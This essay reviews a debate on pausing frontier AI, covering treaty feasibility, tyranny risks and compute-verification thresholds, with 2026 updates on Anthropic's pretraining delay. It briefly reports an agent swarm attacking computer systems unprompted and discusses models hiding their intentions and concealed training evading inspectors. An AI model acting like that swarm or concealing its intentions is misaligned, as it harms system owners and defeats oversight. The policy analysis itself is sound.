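In September 2026, the head of a leading AI company wrote that the time for a pause had come. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that a pause had "made little sense" in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compared studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought current models offered an almost endless supply of insight, and that another year or two of work before they reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

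Two developments had changed Amodei's mind about the pace. First, AI had begun to speed up its own development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet's hardware.

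This is close to what Stein-Perlman and the anonymous researcher had recommended, and it supports their view that safety research gains more from a later slowdown. It answers Bensinger less well. Amodei asked what anyone would have done with extra time in 2023, but Bensinger had wanted that time mainly to build the political arrangements for a longer pause, which does not require strong models. Manheim's claim that governments and companies respond to evidence, and that a pause delays the evidence, also looks more plausible now, because only the behaviour of much stronger models persuaded Amodei.

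Amodei wrote that companies would keep training models under the proposal, so it is still not a pause, but that they would take adequate time to make the models safe and let outside evaluators confirm it. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The anonymous researcher would have based that decision on a standard test instead of the company's belief.

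Anthropic has nevertheless carried out a small unilateral pause. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks from November. It wanted to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*, reported that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

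Anthropic's delay is a useful test of Manheim's suspicion about smokescreens. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes that the delay covers pretraining but not all research and development, so improved methods can accumulate much as he predicted. But Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment projects, according to Rojas, and IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (2026) mentions postponed product launches. The company has also promised outside evaluators access like that of its employees. Bensinger thought a commitment of this kind, with dates, staff numbers and inspectors, could earn 75% confidence.

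None of it binds a competitor. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the September essay, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, particularly on the advice of the company that was winning the race. Amodei himself wanted laws and international coordination to follow, and acknowledged that some useful agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

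Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so small it nearly left him speechless. He had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down is not enough and the driver has to stop.

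Häggström assumed, optimistically in his view, that once AI began to improve itself, it would need six more generations of models to reach the most dangerous level. Six 14-day waits would delay this by at most twelve weeks, and by less in practice, because people and older models would continue the research during the waits. According to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Amodei wants the law to require waits of 60 to 90 days. Six of those would total 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra year or two that Amodei hoped to gain.

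## Whether a global moratorium could work, and whether it should

Manheim wanted a treaty because a waiting period in American law would not bind a lab in China. This proposal drew some of the heaviest criticism of the debate week. Some opponents thought governments would never agree to a treaty, others feared what would happen if they did, and Belrose held both views.

### Belrose's case against a pause

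In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Belrose argued that a global pause was very unlikely, and that a successful one would do more harm than good. So many readers conflated these claims that Belrose added a note explaining that either one was enough to reject the idea of a global pause.

Belrose doubted that a treaty would work because each country would gain enormously by staying out, or by signing and cheating. Advocates would also have to convince every capable government that alignment is as hard as they think, including the government of China, where the public is among the most optimistic about AI. Belrose thought the likely result was a pause in only America and some allied countries. Labs there could secretly train models on computers abroad, the least cautious researchers would take jobs with foreign companies, and other governments would invest heavily to get ahead. Once those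 countries began to catch up, political pressure would force a hasty end to the pause, causing the sudden jump in capability that Belrose feared most.

One commenter pointed out that some of these predictions are hard to reconcile. Belrose also expected paused countries to be tempted to go to war over foreign AI projects, but a country worried enough to consider war would be unlikely to let its own companies move abroad. This is a good objection to the list as a whole, but it weakens the main worry less, because a single lax country with enough chips could host the work.

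Manheim complained that Belrose was attacking a temporary pause in a few countries, when he had proposed national measures leading to a treaty. Belrose answered that calling a measure a stopgap doesn't guarantee that the treaty will follow. That is a fair objection to the trigger law, which could leave a few countries paused alone, but not to the monitoring and enforcement Manheim proposed, which would be useful even without a treaty.

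Belrose also expected a pause to harm alignment research by limiting it to models no stronger than GPT-4. Before GPT-3, researchers had no general-purpose system to study, and Belrose thought their theories had achieved little and may have misled the field. Commenters replied that GPT-4 alone could occupy researchers for years, since research into how models work internally had barely progressed beyond models the size of GPT-2. Belrose conceded that research wouldn't return to pure theory, but still expected its quality to fall considerably. The commenters' argument is more convincing for a pause of a year or two, but Belrose's gets stronger as the pause gets longer.

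Belrose was in any case optimistic about alignment. Developers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain, and the standard training algorithm uses all of those numbers to calculate which small changes would improve the model's behaviour. Belrose inferred that training would almost surely weaken any secret plan to kill people, because such a plan does nothing to earn better ratings. A commenter objected that a trained model resembles a program with a billion unlabelled parameters and no documentation, so developers can read the numbers without understanding them. Belrose thought the algorithm could work without that understanding. But it corrects only what the training process measures, and the two sides disagreed about how a model would behave in situations not covered by training.

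Evidence from 2026 supports one of Belrose's points and weakens another. Amodei's low opinion of the 2023 models as research subjects supports the claim that alignment research needs stronger systems. But Belrose had also written that it was hard to imagine GPT-4 being substantially more aligned than it already was. Whether or not that was true, after the attack by OpenAI's swarm, good behaviour in a chatbot looks like poor evidence about how large groups of agents will behave.

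Belrose objected that enforcing a successful pause would probably take a global government, which could become a permanent tyranny. In the comments, Belrose put the chance of tyranny at 30–40% if efforts to secure a pause worked, and the existential risk from a technical failure of alignment at 1–2%. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the enforced pause is at least fifteen times as dangerous as the problem it is meant to solve. On the same assumption, somebody who put the AI risk at 50% and thought a pause would remove it would accept even a 40% chance of tyranny. Manheim objected that the estimate didn't specify whether the efforts would produce a new world body with military powers or an ordinary treaty with inspections. Belrose allowed some chance that an ordinary treaty would be enough, but considered global governance much more likely to be necessary.

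### Bans that outlast their purpose

Barnett worried that a ban would work and then stay in place. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose legal restrictions that delayed the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and had no predictable end date. By advanced AI he meant systems that can do nearly all human intellectual work, at under $25 for the equivalent of an hour's thinking. The estimate covers very strict licensing as well as an outright ban, and neither would have to last forever. Manheim's moratorium has no end date by design, so it would count if it delayed the spread of such systems that long.

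Barnett found historical examples of both temporary and lasting moratoriums. Biologists soon lifted their voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, and the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, also ended. As lasting examples, he cited the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground, which became a treaty in 1963, and the bans on human cloning and on editing inheritable genes. Germany halted some of its nuclear power for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the halt became part of a complete phase-out. The nuclear testing case is more complicated than Barnett suggests, because the Soviet Union and the United States resumed testing in 1961, two years before the treaty.

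He expected an AI pause to follow the second pattern because he knew of no way to prove a model safe. If a model might hide its intentions even under close examination, a strict standard of proof could take decades or perhaps centuries to meet. The longer the pause lasted, the more afraid governments would also be to lift it, because of overhang.

Meanwhile the ban would become harder to enforce. Barnett noted that the price of computation had halved every two to three years since 1945, and that in computer vision better methods had halved the computation needed for a given result about every nine months. If an international ban on chip production made chips eleven times as expensive, cheaper hardware alone would cancel the increase in about a decade. If methods also kept improving at the computer vision rate, it would take about two years. Governments would therefore have to restrict research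 that anyone can publish, and Barnett thought a pause of more than a few decades might require a global police state, though he admitted he was uncertain. When a reader suggested that a taboo might be enough, as with human cloning, he agreed it was possible but thought it unlikely, because several rich companies were already trying to build the technology and anyone could copy a finished model.

Barnett also argued that a long delay would deprive people now alive of cures and wealth. He accepted that an AI catastrophe would be worse than a police state, but thought the evidence for such a catastrophe was still too abstract to justify risking a police state. He preferred measures such as compulsory liability insurance and licences to deploy powerful systems.

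### Whether a pause concentrates power

Pope's essay, which Belrose recommended as support for the fear of tyranny, is more favourable to a pause than that recommendation suggests. Pope thought AI would concentrate power by default. Developers can test millions of inputs on a model, choose exactly what it learns from and alter it directly, none of which an employer can do to a worker. The most capable models also cost the most to train. Governments and companies would be able to buy loyal intelligence in bulk, whereas today even a dictator needs many people's cooperation.

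Pope thought that a pause affecting all the leading labs equally would very likely reduce concentration, because others could catch up, while one that stopped only half of them would probably increase it. Slower hardware progress might also reduce the biggest companies' advantage. He worried most about rules that would permanently reserve the best AI for a few users. He also thought that a model as capable as GPT-4 could already search a population's messages for dissent, so a ban on larger models would come too late to prevent that.

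Later developments support his worry about the default. *All Watched Over* (2026) notes that AI systems are getting bigger and moving into ever larger data centres, and its author fears that concentrated power "could be the 'default path'". A moratorium might interrupt this trend, but the body that runs it would itself hold a great deal of power. The Intelligence Curse, a website about AI and the concentration of power, criticises the campaign group PauseAI for proposing a global regime that could decide when anyone may train a model with over a billion parameters, even if individual countries objected. PauseAI concedes that centralising AI could create a single point of failure.

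### Manheim's answer

In his second essay, on how a moratorium could fail, Manheim sorted the objections under three headings: many plans are likely to fail, failure makes things worse, and success may be bad.

Manheim agreed that a moratorium treaty was nearly certain to miss its most extreme goals, such as stopping all progress or holding back every country that refused to comply. But he thought his opponents treated negotiation as all or nothing. Nuclear arms talks often stalled but kept restarting because both sides wanted to reduce the risk. A weak treaty can also be the basis for a later one.

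Manheim took the second set of objections more seriously. One was that a treaty can favour the worst actors. Canada, for example, has no nuclear weapons because it followed the rules that North Korea broke to get them. Manheim replied that an AI treaty would let its members continue safety research, and resume development if outsiders were clearly racing ahead. The option to resume protects members from being overtaken, but it also gives each of them a reason to exaggerate outsiders' progress. He admitted that treaty negotiations could distract from other useful work, but wanted companies to set safety standards and countries to regulate dangerous models whether or not a treaty followed.

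On the third, Manheim thought there was "essentially no way" for a treaty to leave everyone wanting to build beneficial AI but unable to, because governments value their sovereignty and treaties that have become irrelevant don't stay in force. A treaty also wouldn't start a war automatically, since governments would still have to choose to fight. He thought that AGI (AI with general human-level abilities) under government control was far more likely to produce a dictatorship than a treaty was. He wrote that even the strongest proposals required little more than stopping production of the best chips, monitoring factories and restraining a very small number of people, though PauseAI's billion-parameter limit goes well beyond that.

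Manheim's reply to Barnett addresses the case where everyone agrees a ban is pointless. But Barnett expected people to keep disagreeing about whether the systems were safe, probably until long after their deployment. Under Manheim's scheme, a ban stays until safety experts reach a consensus, so a lasting disagreement would keep it in place. Manheim accepted this because he, like Elmore, put the burden of proof on developers, and because he wanted governments to be able to stop a dangerous project if they had to. In an exchange under Barnett's essay, he called it foolhardy to refuse to build a stop button merely because it might not be needed.

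Barnett also had a smaller complaint about Manheim's line "contra Matthew Barnett, treaties aren't permanent", objecting that he had never said they were. Manheim apologised and changed the wording to say that the treaties under discussion were not permanent. The complaint was justified, because Barnett's definition had left room for temporary restrictions.

### Nuclear weapons, CFCs and cloning

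Gerald Monroe, a Forum user, challenged the proposal by claiming that nobody in the past 150 years had effectively banned a technology that was very powerful, useful in the short term, and either profitable or of military value. Monroe offered to bet up to $1,000 that Manheim couldn't find a counterexample.

Manheim named two global bans, on CFCs and on human cloning. CFCs, the refrigerants and propellants that damage the ozone layer, were banned even though industry depended on them and the alternatives cost more. Human cloning was banned through a United Nations declaration despite its scientific and medical promise. Manheim admitted that neither example was exactly what Monroe had in mind, and he thought the bet was too imprecise to settle.

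CFCs were useful and profitable, but a manufacturer could switch to another chemical and go on selling refrigerators. The most capable AI has no such substitute unless developers can build a safe version, as Manheim hoped. Cloning a person offers no quick profit or military advantage, so giving it up was easy. Neither case shows that rival powers would give up a technology they expect to decide their future.

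Nuclear weapons come closest to that, and Manheim relied on them most. Many people thought the non-proliferation treaty implausible when governments proposed it, but most of the weapons programmes that existed in the 1970s did not continue. Monroe replied that the great powers had built enormous arsenals first and then made it difficult for weaker countries to follow. Monroe's point is the stronger one about a moratorium, because a moratorium would require the countries or companies in the lead to restrain themselves. The treaty is a much better precedent for slowing the spread of a technology to other states.

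A reader asked Manheim how he would deal with Iran, North Korea and Russia, which might build their own chip factories. He answered that none of the three produced chips or was close to the frontier, so monitoring chips and restricting cloud computing would leave them little chance of speeding up. He added that export controls had helped delay nuclear weapons for decades, and that such states would feel less need for AGI if their rivals weren't building it. He didn't expect this to hold forever, but thought the harder questions could wait until at least the next decade. His answer doesn't work for China, which the reader hadn't asked about, because China makes its own chips and has leading labs.

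Manheim also argued that his proposed moratorium was less restrictive than a full ban on AI, and that unsafe AI was no use to anyone. Monroe wanted to register and audit the big computing clusters without slowing the major labs. Monroe also said that someone looking for an escaped superintelligence could use heat or power consumption to find sites with 10,000 or more of Nvidia's H100 chips. Inspectors enforcing a moratorium could use the same method.

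### What changed Manheim's mind

The debate persuaded Manheim that a full moratorium would be harder to achieve than he had argued using the nuclear analogy, though he still rejected Monroe's view that a moratorium would require a series of extremely improbable events. Barnett mostly convinced him that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, and that governments were more likely than he had thought to adopt a naive pause of fixed length. He agreed with Barnett rather than Bensinger about how bad such a pause might be.

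Manheim was surprised by how badly the terms of the debate had misled people, since many opponents were attacking something that supporters didn't want. He also hadn't expected to meet people who thought AI would be aligned by default, or a sizeable group who wanted to reverse AI progress to before GPT-4 for the sake of safety.

Belrose convinced him that the two sides differed far more in their predictions than in their values. He found this heartening, because new evidence might bring them together. The gap between Belrose's 1–2% and Bensinger's near-certainty of doom is large enough to explain most of their disagreement about a pause. But Barnett also gave more weight than many longtermists do to people alive today, who might die waiting for a cure, and evidence about alignment would not settle that difference in values.

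### How small a training run could inspectors catch?

The debate contained little detail on verification, but researchers have since supplied more. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out what governments would need to carry out a coordinated halt. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) designed a global "Compute Pause Button", which would restrict access to computing power through technical controls, tracing and regulation.

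Barten and Koopmanschap (2026) suggested in *Is a pause enforceable?* that every pause policy may have a breakdown point, a size below which a training run is too small for governments to catch. They examined eight proposals and found that detecting hidden computing capacity was the decisive problem. They concluded that governments could probably enforce a pause as long as dangerous training needs more than about 10,000 H100s or their equivalent, though active concealment may raise that threshold.

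An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. If hidden chips average 40% of that speed, these are the times they would need:

| Training run | 10,000 hidden chips | 1,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP, which Barnett thought might eventually train human-level AI | 3 days | 1 month |
| GPT-4, about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 months | 20 months |
| 10^26 FLOP | 9 to 10 months | 8 years |

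Manheim's limit of GPT-4's size would therefore be hard to enforce today, since 5,000 hidden chips could match GPT-4's training compute in about four months. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would be more practical, because secretly exceeding it would take either several years or a cluster large enough that inspectors could probably find it. One commenter on Belrose's essay had already argued for a high limit, saying that a low one is easier to evade and lets other countries overtake. But Barnett's concern about the long run still applies. If methods ever improve enough for 10^24 FLOP to produce human-level AI, 250 chips could supply that compute in four months, and inspections of large data centres would not find them.

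*AI breakout time*, written shortly before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi in September 2026, borrows its approach to this from the old nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. A similar AI agreement would set a capability that nobody may exceed, perhaps today's frontier, and keep every country far enough below it for others to notice cheating and respond. At the speed assumed in the table, about 8,000 hidden chips would need a year to complete a 10^26 FLOP run. If better methods cut the necessary compute by Larsen's factor of 2.5, the warning time would fall to under five months, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit or slow the research.

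MIRI's researchers want to ban large-scale AI training and also restrict research. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher proposed an international body that would monitor AI development and enforce these limits with sanctions against violators and, if necessary, the destruction of their infrastructure. Scher acknowledged that inspectors might struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. Restrictions on research are particularly hard to check because a new training method can fit in a short file. Possible tools include whistleblowers, search warrants, reviews of training code and ordinary intelligence gathering, but some of them are not ready to use.

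In its draft agreement of late 2025, MIRI admits several of the costs that opponents named in 2023. The agreement would give up America's technological lead and some benefits of AI, and inspections could leak secrets. It would also create some routes to authoritarian rule, though its drafters think the present course creates more. They describe the agreement as a goal to reach in stages. It is much closer to Belrose's and Barnett's picture of enforcement than Manheim's comparison with building permits was, although it still falls well short of a world government.

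The political obstacle has hardly changed. In November 2026 the American president, Donald Trump, came out against robust regulation of AI, and an enforceable treaty would be more demanding than any domestic rule. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* recommends nuclear arms control as a model for declared limits and crisis channels, but doubts that its means of enforcement would work for AI. It also raises the questions of whether the United States would accept a freeze without being able to verify China's compliance, and whether China would pause while American firms were ahead. Better inspections could help with the first problem, but even perfect inspections would not solve the second unless the agreement let Chinese labs catch up first.
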